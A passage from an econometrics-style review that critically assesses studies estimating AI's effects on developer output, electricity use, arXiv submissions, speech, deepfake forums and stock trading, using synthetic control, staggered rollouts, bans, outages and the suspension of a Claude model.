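He and colleagues argue that the last two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they remove the company-wide rise in early 2026 as a calendar effect. This objection is fair if AI also caused the rise among supposed non-users. It may have, since 36 of these 113 people had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. If the rise had another cause, removing it is correct.

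Using early adopters as a comparison group doesn't easily explain the gap, because a growing effect would normally make the two-way estimate too low, and here it is higher than the others. Another possible explanation is that the regression counts developers as AI users only in months with recorded use. A developer who is on holiday for most of a month writes little code and may not open the AI tool, so AI would appear to help even if it had no effect.

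The early adopters' output was also nearly two standard deviations above that of other developers before they started using AI. The developer terms remove permanent differences like this one, but not changes that begin in the same month as AI use, such as a move to a new project. Adopters' output did not diverge significantly in the months before they started.

Colleagues who didn't use AI may have been affected too. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If non-users spent more time reviewing other people's code, they had less time to write their own, and the comparison overstates the benefit of AI.

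He and colleagues also looked for effects of three model releases from Anthropic: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Comparing everyone's output before and after each release was uninformative, because a placebo date in August 2025 produced effects as large as those of the real releases. They then added month terms and compared AI users with non-users in the same month. Each estimate is the additional gain among users after that date:

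| Date | Additional gain among AI users | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | +18% | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.5 | −1% | not significant |
| Opus 4.6 | −22% | 0.16 |
| August 2025 (placebo) | +10% | 0.20 |

The August placebo date was not ideal because Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out that month, so some of the estimated effect could be real. The comparison had also become very weak by the end of the study, because only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use after Opus 4.6. It also could not detect benefits shared by users and non-users, such as those from AI programs that reviewed everybody's code.

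### Treating many launches as one rollout

A model may reach the whole world on one day, but the data centres that run it are in particular places. In *Certificates without Electrons*, Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) used these locations to build a staggered design from separate launches. They linked each model to AI data centres that its developer owned or used, and counted fossil-fuel generators within 20 miles of those centres as exposed. They then stacked 19 releases and compared exposed generators with others around each release date.

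The data contain 35.6 million hourly observations from 2021 to 2023. Compared with the month before a release, exposed generators produced an extra 5.20 megawatt-hours per hour two months after it, or about 2.4% of an average generator's output. But they also produced an extra 6.33 megawatt-hours per hour two months before the release.

Golden and colleagues attribute the earlier increase to training the model. That is possible, but non-parallel trends would also produce a difference before the release, as would a chance dip in output near the data centres in the month before release, which is the baseline. A separate test found no significant difference before the releases (p = 0.32), which is hard to reconcile with a highly significant estimate of 6.33.

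Stacking also can't remove the effects of earlier releases from the exposed generators' baseline. A handful of companies made most of the models, so a generator near a Google data centre may be exposed to one release after another. Its output before a new model then includes the electricity used by older ones. Data centre ownership also doesn't show where a company ran a particular model. The researchers could confirm training locations for only a few models, and acknowledge that assuming a model's activity was spread across all its developer's data centres could bias the estimates in either direction.

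The evidence for the study's most striking results is weaker. The study links AI to between 0.5 and 1 extra power outages a year for the average customer, but this estimate comes from an ordinary two-way fixed-effects regression. Golden and colleagues chose that method because they had data on only about 70 utilities, and they used the stacked design as a check.

They did not observe the reported rise of up to 25% in wholesale electricity prices. They calculated it from the estimated rise in demand and the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which supply increases when the price rises by 1%:

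percentage price rise = percentage demand rise / supply elasticity.

For the most affected zone, they report an elasticity of 31.64 and a price rise of 25.39%. With these figures, the formula implies that demand rose by about 800%. At least one of the figures must therefore be wrong or mislabeled, so the 25% price rise is not a reliable estimate.

### Why this design rarely fits a model launch

Most consumer launches are staggered too little to study. For example, the European Union waited slightly longer for GPT-4o's voice mode. Researchers might be able to detect a change in how people used the app from that short delay, but probably not a change in voice fraud. Country bans can create longer gaps, but they create other problems.

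Even a long gap between two countries' launch dates may not help researchers estimate an AI tool's effect on fraud, because callers in the country with the tool can target people in the country without it. Victims' complaints would then rise in both countries, and comparing the two would miss some or all of the effect.

Slow effects are especially hard to measure because the comparison group shrinks as access spreads. Change.org's Australian users went without the writing tool for only eleven weeks after its full launch elsewhere. In a voluntary rollout, the last people to start may also be unusual, like developers who still avoid AI when almost all their colleagues use it. Collecting more data after everyone has access doesn't help, because no comparison group remains.

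The most convincing evidence from rollouts tends to involve a tool inside one platform or firm. This makes it easier to establish what people received, but harder to generalise the results. The Change.org study does not show how ChatGPT's release affected online campaigning, and a study of support agents reveals little about what happens when customers get their own chatbots.

Developers could make better evidence possible with little extra effort. When they release a feature gradually because computing power is limited, they could choose the order of regions or accounts at random and publish the dates afterwards. Eager users would then no longer tend to get access first. For outcomes that cross borders, such as fraud, researchers would still need records that connect the harm to the account that caused it.

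## Building a comparison series with synthetic control

When a tool reaches everyone on the same day, no group is still waiting for access, and sometimes only one series is clearly affected. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues faced this problem when they studied Stack Overflow. They compared it with four other sites, weighted equally, but a sceptic could question both the choice of sites and the equal weights. Synthetic control deals with the weighting by calculating each series' weight from the data before the release.

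### Choosing the weights

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a donor pool, meaning a set of series that the release should not affect but that respond to the same outside forces as the affected series.
2. Using only data from before the release, find the weights w_1 to w_J that minimise

   sum over periods t of (Y_t − w_1 D_1t − … − w_J D_Jt)²,

   where Y_t is the affected series and D_jt is donor j. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one.
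3. Apply the same weights to the donors after the release. The estimated effect in each period is Y_t minus this weighted average.

In a hypothetical example, reports of impostor scams are the affected series, and reports of two other kinds of fraud are the donors. Each series is scaled to start at 100, because an average of the donors can't match a series much larger than all of them.

| Reports (first quarter = 100) | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4, after the launch |
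|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor scams | 100 | 104 | 112 | 138 |
| Undelivered goods | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Fake lotteries | 100 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| Synthetic control (0.6 and 0.4) | 100 | 104 | 112 | 120 |

Weights of 0.6 on undelivered goods and 0.4 on fake lotteries reproduce the first three quarters exactly. The counterfactual for the fourth quarter is 120, so the estimated effect is 18 points, or 15%.

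The rules about weights keep the counterfactual within the range of the donors. An ordinary regression can also be written as a weighted average, but some of its weights may be negative. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, illustrates this with a study of German reunification's effect on West Germany's income per head. A regression gave four countries negative weights, whereas the synthetic control was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. Readers can use these weights to work out the direction of a possible error. If reunification also hurt Austria's economy, for example, the estimated damage to West Germany is too small.

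### What the early fit shows

The case for trusting a good fit rests on a model of what moves the series:

reports in series j = common trend + outside force × sensitivity of series j + noise.

The outside force could be news coverage of scams, which changes from month to month and affects some kinds of report more than others. Difference-in-differences fails if that force changes and the exposed group is more sensitive to it than the comparison group. A synthetic control can still work, because a weighted average of a very sensitive donor and a less sensitive one may match the exposed group's sensitivity. Nobody observes the sensitivities, but an average that follows the exposed group's series through years of ups and downs probably has about the same sensitivity.

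Three quarters of pre-launch data, as in the example, are far too few to show that a combination of donors tracks the affected series. With a short history, noisy data or many donors, some combination will fit by chance and then diverge from the series after the launch. Abadie therefore recommends a long pre-launch period and a pool limited to donors that resemble the affected series. The long period helps only if the combination fits well throughout it.

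If the early fit is poor, Abadie advises against using the method. The fit is poor when, for instance, the affected series has always grown faster than every donor, so no average of the donors can match it. Converting the data to growth rates sometimes helps, but it also increases the noise relative to the signal.

The weights depend only on pre-release data, so researchers can publish them before a planned release. Doing so prevents them from later changing the donor pool to get the result they want.

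### Adding difference-in-differences

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, combine the two methods. Their estimate is

(affected series after − weighted average of affected series before)

− sum over donors of w_j × (donor j after − weighted average of donor j before).

This has the form of difference-in-differences, with two sets of weights. The donor weights have to make the synthetic series run parallel to the affected one, but the two can be at different levels because the subtraction removes any constant gap. The time weights determine how much each earlier period counts towards the baseline. They are larger for periods in which the donors' values best predict their values after the release, up to a constant. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), which uses the method to study the coding assistant GitHub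 Copilot, says this gives more weight to recent periods. Recent periods often do get more weight, but the formula doesn't require it.

Arkhangelsky and colleagues tried all three methods on a well-known case, California's 1989 rise in cigarette taxes, with 38 other states as donors:

| Method | Change in packs per person per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
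| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

Smoking in California was already falling faster than in the average state, so the first estimate probably exaggerates the effect of the tax. Arkhangelsky and colleagues argue that when the second and third estimates differ, the third is often more credible. However, the third estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about −28 to +2, so the tax may have had no effect, while the interval for synthetic control excludes zero.

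### Reassigning the release to each donor

With one affected series, there is no sample from which to calculate an ordinary standard error. Researchers usually pretend instead that the release affected each donor in turn. They build a synthetic control for that donor from the other series and calculate

ratio = typical gap after the release / typical gap before it,

where the typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap. Dividing by the earlier gap prevents a donor that never fitted well from looking like a large effect. The p-value is the share of all series, including the affected one, whose ratio is at least as large as the affected one's.

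This makes the number of donors very important. If the affected series ranks first among 15, the p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, and a larger effect could not make it smaller. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 20 series. Corpus and colleagues checked their Change.org results by comparing Canada and Great Britain with weighted averages of Australia, New Zealand and India. With only three donors, a test of this kind could not have produced a p-value below 1/4. Adding unsuitable donors to get a smaller p-value is not a solution, because it increases the risk of a close fit by chance.

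The p-value is also weaker evidence of an effect than it would be in a randomised trial, because the series affected by a new model was not chosen at random. It measures how unusual the affected series is among the available series, and something other than the release may have made it unusual.

### Mathematics papers in 2026

Researchers in mathematics and physics post most of their new papers on the website arXiv, which sorts them into subject archives. The mathematics archive listed 47,127 entries from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) studied this sudden rise.

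They used 18 other archives as donors and left out mathematical physics because it shares many papers with mathematics. After removing seasonal patterns and taking logarithms, they fitted the weights to monthly data from January 2018 to December 2025. They also added a penalty to the minimisation,

average squared gap + 0.01 × (w_1² + … + w_18²),

which spreads the weight over more donors. Physics archives received about 87% of it, led by astrophysics with 13%, and computer science received only 2%.

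| Period | Gap | Synthetic control | Actual entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −0.2% | 45,399 | 45,310 |
| 2023 | +0.7% | 47,462 | 47,789 |
| 2024 | +1.6% | 51,248 | 52,081 |
| 2025 | −1.9% | 56,834 | 55,753 |
| January–August 2026 | +11.9% | 42,113 | 47,127 |

The synthetic count for 2026 is 19% above the actual count for the same months of 2025, so more than half of the 33.5% rise could be expected from the increase among the donors.

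The gaps in the table are small before 2026 partly because the weights were chosen to make them small, so they can't by themselves show that AI had no particular effect on mathematics until then. A fairer test is to stop the fitting earlier and forecast the next eight months. When Nee and colleagues did this, the gaps were 1.1% in 2023, 1.9% in 2024 and −6.6% in 2025. The 2023 test is close to a study of ChatGPT's launch, and it shows almost no change specific to mathematics.

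If the method can be off by −6.6% in a year without a surge, an error of several points in 2026 would not be surprising. Refitting the weights with 2025 included probably also shifted them towards donors that grew slowly that year, which would lower the 2026 counterfactual and widen the gap.

Mathematics ranked first among the 15 archives that fitted well enough to compare, so p = 0.067. Even that value overstates the evidence, because Nee and colleagues chose to study mathematics after seeing its count surge, and an archive chosen for standing out is likely to rank first whatever the cause.

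The researchers ended the fitting period in January 2026, a date not defined by any release, so their results don't tie the effect to a launch. They suggest that models only then became good enough at mathematics for routine use, or that researchers needed several years to learn how to use them. In either case, a study of the months after ChatGPT's launch would have been about three years too early. But other explanations also fit the timing. In late 2025 and January 2026, arXiv responded to a flood of nonscientific papers by tightening its rules on who may submit without another researcher's endorsement. This could have reduced submissions in some donor fields more than in mathematics, or changed when people submitted.

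Evidence from outside the synthetic control makes AI a plausible cause. Submissions grew in 29 of 30 branches of mathematics, which is hard to explain with one fashionable topic. The number of author names that appeared on at least ten papers in eight months rose from 107 to 289, and the number of single-author papers rose by 55%. This pattern would appear if AI made papers easier to write or theorems easier to prove, so it doesn't show which capability mattered.

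### When AI reaches the donors

The most serious problem with the arXiv study is that physicists use AI too. Donor contamination is what spillover becomes in this design: the release changes the donors, and the counterfactual moves with them. The measured gap is then related to the true effect by

1 + true effect = (1 + measured gap) × (1 + effect on the donors).

If AI raised the donors' entries by 5%, the synthetic count without AI would have been 42,113 / 1.05, or about 40,108. The true effect on mathematics would be

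47,127 / 40,108 − 1 = 17.5%.

If AI had raised submissions in the donor fields by 20%, the true effect would be 34%. A tool that increased submissions equally in every field would produce no gap between the actual and synthetic series.

A straight-line trend fitted to mathematics' own growth before ChatGPT uses no donors, so AI's effect on donors can't contaminate it. The 2026 count is 36.8% above that trend, which would agree with the synthetic control if AI had raised the donors by about 22%. But the gap grows to 62.1% if the trend starts in 2020 instead of 2018, so the trend is a poor guide to how much contamination there was.

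Comparing donor pools is more informative. Nee and colleagues repeated the analysis with three different starting years for each pool:

| Donor pool | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Main pool | 10.6% to 11.9% |
| Mathematical physics added | 9.6% to 11.2% |
| Computer science, statistics and quantum physics removed | 14.5% to 14.9% |
| Six archives outside physics only | −3.4% to +11.3% |

The gap grows when the fields that are closest to mathematics or probably use AI most are left out. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would growth in those fields for other reasons. Quantum physics, for example, rose by 30% in 2026, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. The last pool, which contains computer science and statistics, gives the smallest gaps, but its early fit was two to four times worse than the main pool's, so Nee and colleagues were right to set it aside.

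Removing donors that the release may have affected can also remove the most similar ones. The fields most like mathematics respond to the same changes in funding and hiring, but they are also the most likely to benefit from an AI model that can do mathematics. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024), in *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, give a procedure for detecting affected donors, along with bounds on the bias if it keeps an affected donor or drops an unaffected one. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) points out that sometimes most or all of the donors are affected, which makes dropping them impractical. It instead estimates the spillovers together with the main effect, which requires knowing in advance what form the spillovers take.

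Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, keep the affected donors and correct for them. Suppose mathematical physics has a weight of 0.3 in synthetic mathematics, and mathematics has a weight of 0.4 in synthetic mathematical physics. If the measured gaps are 10 points for mathematics and 2 for mathematical physics, the true effects m and p satisfy

m − 0.3p = 10

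p − 0.4m = 2,

which gives m = 12.0 and p = 6.8. This works because the remaining weight in each synthetic control belongs to unaffected donors. If AI had reached every archive, the equations would have no unique solution, since adding the same effect to every series leaves all the gaps unchanged. No reweighting can recover an effect that all the series share.

### Words as donors

One way around the problem is to ask a question for which a shared effect doesn't matter. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people have begun to speak like ChatGPT. Its latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, and an audio classifier removed episodes that sounded scripted. The affected series is the monthly share of episodes containing a word ChatGPT favours, and the donors are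 other words.

To find the favoured words, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit texts written by people and recorded which words became more common. "Delve" came top. They chose donors for each favoured word as follows:

1. Keep the half of the vocabulary whose frequency the models changed least.
2. Remove the 20 words closest in meaning to the favoured word. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", the use of "explore" falls, and including it would exaggerate the effect.
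3. From the rest, take the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the launch, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. It ranked first among 101 words, so the p-value was 1/101, or 0.010. Ranking first with only ten donors would have given a p-value of 1/11, or 0.091. The rise was about 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

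Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have changed the use of the donor words too. But their claim is about ChatGPT's preferences, so they only need to show that favoured words rose more than neutral ones. Across 3,535 words, use accelerated most for the 1% that the models favoured most, by an average of about 7% a year relative to their synthetic controls, compared with about 1% for the whole vocabulary. At 28 placebo dates before ChatGPT, the favoured words showed almost no acceleration.

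This ties the change to a particular product more convincingly than the arXiv study does, because the researchers derived the prediction from the models' output. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot. When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and in the last six months of data it was 15% below the synthetic control in science and technology podcasts. By then, the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. An analyst who compared only the first and last years would have concluded that ChatGPT made people say "delve" less often.

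### Countries without ChatGPT

Donors can also come from places where the tool was not officially available. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compares 120 countries that had access to ChatGPT from the start with 27 that never had it officially. Italy's temporary ban in 2023, by contrast, took the tool away from people who were already using it. The outcomes in the paper come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A push is an upload of changes, and a repository is a project.

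| Estimated effect per 100,000 people | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Baseline average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | +899 | +595 (not significant) | +646 | 742 |
| Repositories | +1,657 | +465 (not significant) | +205 (not significant) | 1,098 |
| Developers | +579 | +14 (not significant) | +52 (not significant) | 527 |

The first column would mean that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developers, which is hard to believe. The countries with access probably had more programmers to begin with, so equal percentage growth everywhere would look like an effect of ChatGPT in a comparison of levels. Matching the earlier trends removes most of the supposed effect on developers and repositories.

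The effect on pushes remains, but it is also suspiciously large. The increase of 646 pushes is 87% of the baseline, even though it is averaged over whole countries, where many programmers had not yet tried ChatGPT. It is also unclear how much time after ChatGPT's launch the data cover, because Quispe and Grijalba describe 13 quarters of data, ending in early 2023, but the 2,352 observations in their results come to 16 quarters per country.

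Some programmers in the 27 countries got access to ChatGPT anyway, and this contamination would make these estimates too small. Donors can also have shocks of their own, and Abadie recommends dropping those that do. The 27 presumably include Russia, which many programmers left in 2022. If their departure reduced Russian activity on GitHub, the counterfactual would be too low and the effect of ChatGPT would look too large.

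### Deepfake forums after a law and a closure

The method works the same way for the date of a law or a site closure as for a launch. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether activity fell on three other sites. They treated the vote and the shutdown as one event because the two were so close together.

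The donors were non-deepfake pornographic sections of the same site. This choice controls for anything that affects the whole site, such as an outage or growing membership. The data covered 25 weeks before the vote and 23 weeks after it.

| Section | Weekly posts relative to synthetic control | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
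| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. They count the 4chan result as significant because it has the smallest p-value possible with ten series, but even that p-value is weak evidence. The result could also reflect 4chan's outage from 14 to 25 April, if the people who request fake images returned faster than other users.

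On Website A, posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. When the researchers moved the start date back to 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap was similar, at 763 posts a week. Moving the date doesn't show whether users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one, or whether something else changed in March.

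Contamination is possible here too. People who came from MrDeepfakes may also have posted in the donor sections, which would make the estimated increase too small. Users on Website B label their own posts, so some of the extra "AI-generated" posts could be images that people would previously have filed under "celebrities".

A larger problem is that better or cheaper image generators would increase deepfakes but have little effect on the donors, which contain ordinary pornography. This would widen the gap even if neither the law nor the closure had any effect. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that posting on these sites didn't collapse, but much weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused it to grow.

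## Bans, outages and suspensions

Removing a tool that people already use can reveal more about its effects than its launch did. When people adopt a tool slowly, its launch has little effect at first. A ban two years later affects everyone who has adopted the tool by then, so its effect should be much larger and easier to distinguish from noise.

Bans, outages and suspensions start suddenly, and users don't choose the date, though they often choose when to start using a tool. A government order or a server failure cuts off busy and idle programmers alike.

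If the tool comes back, the researcher gets another test, in which the indicator should move in the opposite direction. A reversal design combines the two:

reversal contrast = (average before + average after) / 2 − average during.

Suppose complaints grow for reasons unrelated to AI, from 100 in the week before an outage to 110 during it and 120 in the week after. Comparing the first two weeks suggests that the outage raised complaints by 10. The reversal contrast is (100 + 120) / 2 − 110 = 0. A steady trend cancels if the periods before and after are equally far from the interruption. Another event could still mislead the researcher, but only if it started and ended at about the same times as the interruption.

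### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. Researchers have compared GitHub activity in Italy with activity in other European countries and reached conflicting results.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers were about 50% less likely to publish a software release, meaning a finished version that other people can install, on the first two working days of the ban. The difference was gone by the third day. It was found only among users who list an organisation on their profile, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. The sample contained roughly 960 such users in Italy, and only 2.4% of users published a release on a typical day, so the drop amounts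 to about 23 missing releases. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 9% to 91%.

The researchers think developers lost time looking for ways round the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 0.52 on an index from 0 to 1 on the first working day, then faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week. If this explanation is right, the drop in releases reflects time lost getting round the ban more than the effect of working without ChatGPT.

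A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more developers and four working days on each side of the ban. Its main measure, whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, did not change significantly overall. Users who had joined since 2017 became about 8% more likely to be active, though this was significant only at the 10% level, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced users resolved fewer bug reports and other requests. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing down beginners, who could not easily spot them.

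In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) counted new projects, code changes and pull requests over 16 weeks. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the country's ChatGPT ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. The quarter of users with the newest accounts produced 15.2% less, while the others' output did not change significantly.

| Study | Users, all countries | Compared with | Period after the ban began | Main result |
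|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | 2 working days | Releases down about 50% in one group |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | about 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | Newer users slightly more active |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks of ban, 4 weeks after | Newer users' output down 15.2% |

The length of the study explains only part of the disagreement. For the first week alone, Bonabi and colleagues estimate an overall fall of 7.9%, while the 2024 paper covers most of the same days and finds a small, insignificant rise. The studies also measure different outcomes, so a developer who makes six code changes a day instead of ten is less productive by one measure but still active by the other. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar patterns when they use counts, so the difference in measures can't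 be the whole explanation either. The studies also define beginners and experienced users differently.

The 6.4% estimate depends somewhat on the baseline. The weekly estimates in *Beyond Code* show Italian output drifting down relative to the comparison countries before the ban, although none of those weeks differs significantly from the last one. The fall is about 4% when measured against only the four weeks before the ban. A reversal contrast with four weeks on each side gives about 5%, so the drift doesn't fully account for the result.

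Holidays might explain more of the fall. About four fifths of it comes from the first and last weeks of the ban, and the last week included Liberation Day, an Italian holiday that France does not share. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but the holiday fell on a Tuesday in 2023, so this adjustment would miss people who also took the Monday off.

Another of Bonabi and colleagues' findings fails the reversal test. Code reviews, issue reports and discussions did not fall significantly during the ban, but rose to 9.6% above their original level after it ended. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that getting ChatGPT back freed up time for helping others. But developers also had ChatGPT before the ban, so access alone can't explain why they helped more afterwards.

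It is also unclear how much access to AI Italians lost. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the rival chatbots Bard and Claude were still accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues cite launch dates showing that neither had yet launched in Europe. They agree that GitHub Copilot remained available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects whose languages Copilot supported and by 8.5% in those whose languages it didn't. This difference could be due to some developers switching to Copilot, or to chance.

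To check whether VPN use had affected their results, Bonabi and colleagues re-estimated the effects using only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people had a VPN by then. That assumption is doubtful, because searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day. If some Italians kept using ChatGPT, the estimated effects would be too small.

### Stock trading while ChatGPT was down

Outages are much shorter than bans but more common. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that investors traded fewer US shares while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from the researchers' university report different falls in trading, about 10% of average volume in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and about 6% in Lee's *Accounting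 for AI in the stock market*.

During ChatGPT outages, trading volume fell more for companies that had just published news, which is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to digest it. According to Chong, the decline did not become marked until about 30 minutes into an outage. This suggests that investors used ChatGPT for research rather than for placing orders.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) studies small investors during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted 101 minutes on average. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for 2,340 stocks. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%.

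The study also tests whether ChatGPT makes investors herd, or trade in the same direction at the same time. During outages, the strongest common movement in share prices explained 11.4% of the variation across the market, compared with 17.0% at the matched times. Volatility fell by 9%, and the part of it shared by the whole market fell by 27.5%. The study concludes that ChatGPT gives many people similar ideas, so they make the same mistakes rather than different ones.

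Cheng and colleagues also found lower volatility during outages, but they interpret this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. They think ChatGPT makes prices more informative in the long run. Outages can show that volatility falls without ChatGPT, but not which explanation is right. To distinguish between the explanations, Xiaoxue He checked whether prices later reversed, as they should after an overreaction. Prices reversed after small investors sold, but not after they bought.

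The herding results are less certain than one would expect from 1.56 million observations. All stocks share the market's movements, so the study has only 21 independent events for measuring market-wide volatility. Its placebo test moves each outage to the day before. The placebo effects on trading were not statistically significant, but they were also negative, with t-statistics more than half as large as those for the real outages. If the standard errors were similar, much of the measured fall in trading was already present the day before the outage. Adding control days after each outage would help, because without them any steady decline in trading looks like an effect of the outage.

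### Outages may not be random

An outage is a good natural experiment only if its timing is unrelated to the outcome. Xiaoxue He identified the causes of 11 of the 21 outages. They included software bugs, database faults and a power failure at a data centre, and none had an obvious connection to share prices. The causes of the other ten are unknown, and some outages follow heavy demand. The Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?* reports that an overloaded login system took ChatGPT down in late April 2026.

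Outages caused by heavy demand could bias the estimate in either direction. Surprising news might send people to both ChatGPT and their brokers. If the extra load caused an outage, trading would be unusually busy during it, and the study would understate the effect of losing ChatGPT. If students overloaded ChatGPT on a slow day for the market, the study would overstate the effect. The results barely changed when Xiaoxue He excluded company news and major economic announcements, which makes bias from news less likely.

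Even a purely technical failure can mislead researchers if it also disables other services. A power cut at a cloud provider, for example, could take down a trading app along with ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues searched news reports for other services that had failed at the same times. A researcher could also separately analyse outages with a known, isolated cause, and check whether chatbot traffic was already unusual in the hour before each failure.

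Newer data cover many more interruptions. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of outages at 30 AI providers, lists 303 disruptions at Anthropic from January 2025 to October 2026 that each affected developers for between an hour and a day. That is nearly one every two days, so a five-day control period would usually contain other outages.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export-control directive forced it to withdraw the model from all customers, and access returned on 1 July. The best remaining Claude model was Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. Researchers can therefore use the suspension to estimate the effect of having Fable 5 rather than its predecessor, whereas the Italian ban allows an estimate closer to the effect of having a chatbot at all.

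*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied GitHub pull requests whose descriptions named the Claude model that helped write them. It compared an affected group of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. The outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged into the project within seven days.

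| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Affected group's pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 9–12 June | 82.3% |
| Suspended | 15–30 June | 0.9% |
| Restored | 2–15 July | 26.9% |

Hua used a difference-in-differences regression with developer and day fixed effects to compare the average of the two phases with Fable 5 to the suspension. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

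A direct comparison of the two models would have been misleading, because much of the gap in their merge rates apparently came from who used each model and on what. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of pull requests naming Opus 4.8, the older model, and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer significant.

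The suspension has its own weaknesses as evidence. Hua's placebo test compares the two weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension. The affected group had no access in either period, so the true difference is zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the main result. The two periods with access lasted three days and two weeks, so a steady trend would not cancel exactly. Adjusting for such a trend gave an estimate of +1.6, similar to the main result.

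Developers name a model in few of their pull requests, and may do so more often when the model is new. During the suspension, only about 7% of the affected developers' pull requests had a line crediting Claude. Hua repeated the analysis with all their pull requests and found a change of +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But Fable 5 appeared in only 14% of these pull requests in the first phase and 2% after its return, so even a large benefit would barely have changed the result.

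### From the effect of access to the effect of use

Developers did not use Fable 5 for everything when they had it, so the 1.4 points understate any benefit to the pull requests that did use it. The usual conversion is

effect of use = effect of access / change in the share using the tool.

Use of Fable 5 was 81.4 percentage points higher in the first phase than during the suspension, and 26.0 points higher after the return, an average difference of about 54 points. Dividing Hua's unrounded estimate by 0.54 gives +2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The division scales the estimate and its interval equally, so it does not make the evidence any stronger.

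Estimates are especially noisy when use changes only a little. The estimate is +0.8 (−4.6 to +6.2) for the first phase alone and +8.5 (−6.3 to +23.4) for the weeks after the return.

The calculation also assumes that access affects the merge rate only through the pull requests that use the tool. That would be wrong if developers postponed their hardest tasks until Fable 5 came back. The easier tasks they did instead would raise the merge rate during the suspension and make Fable 5 look less useful than it was.

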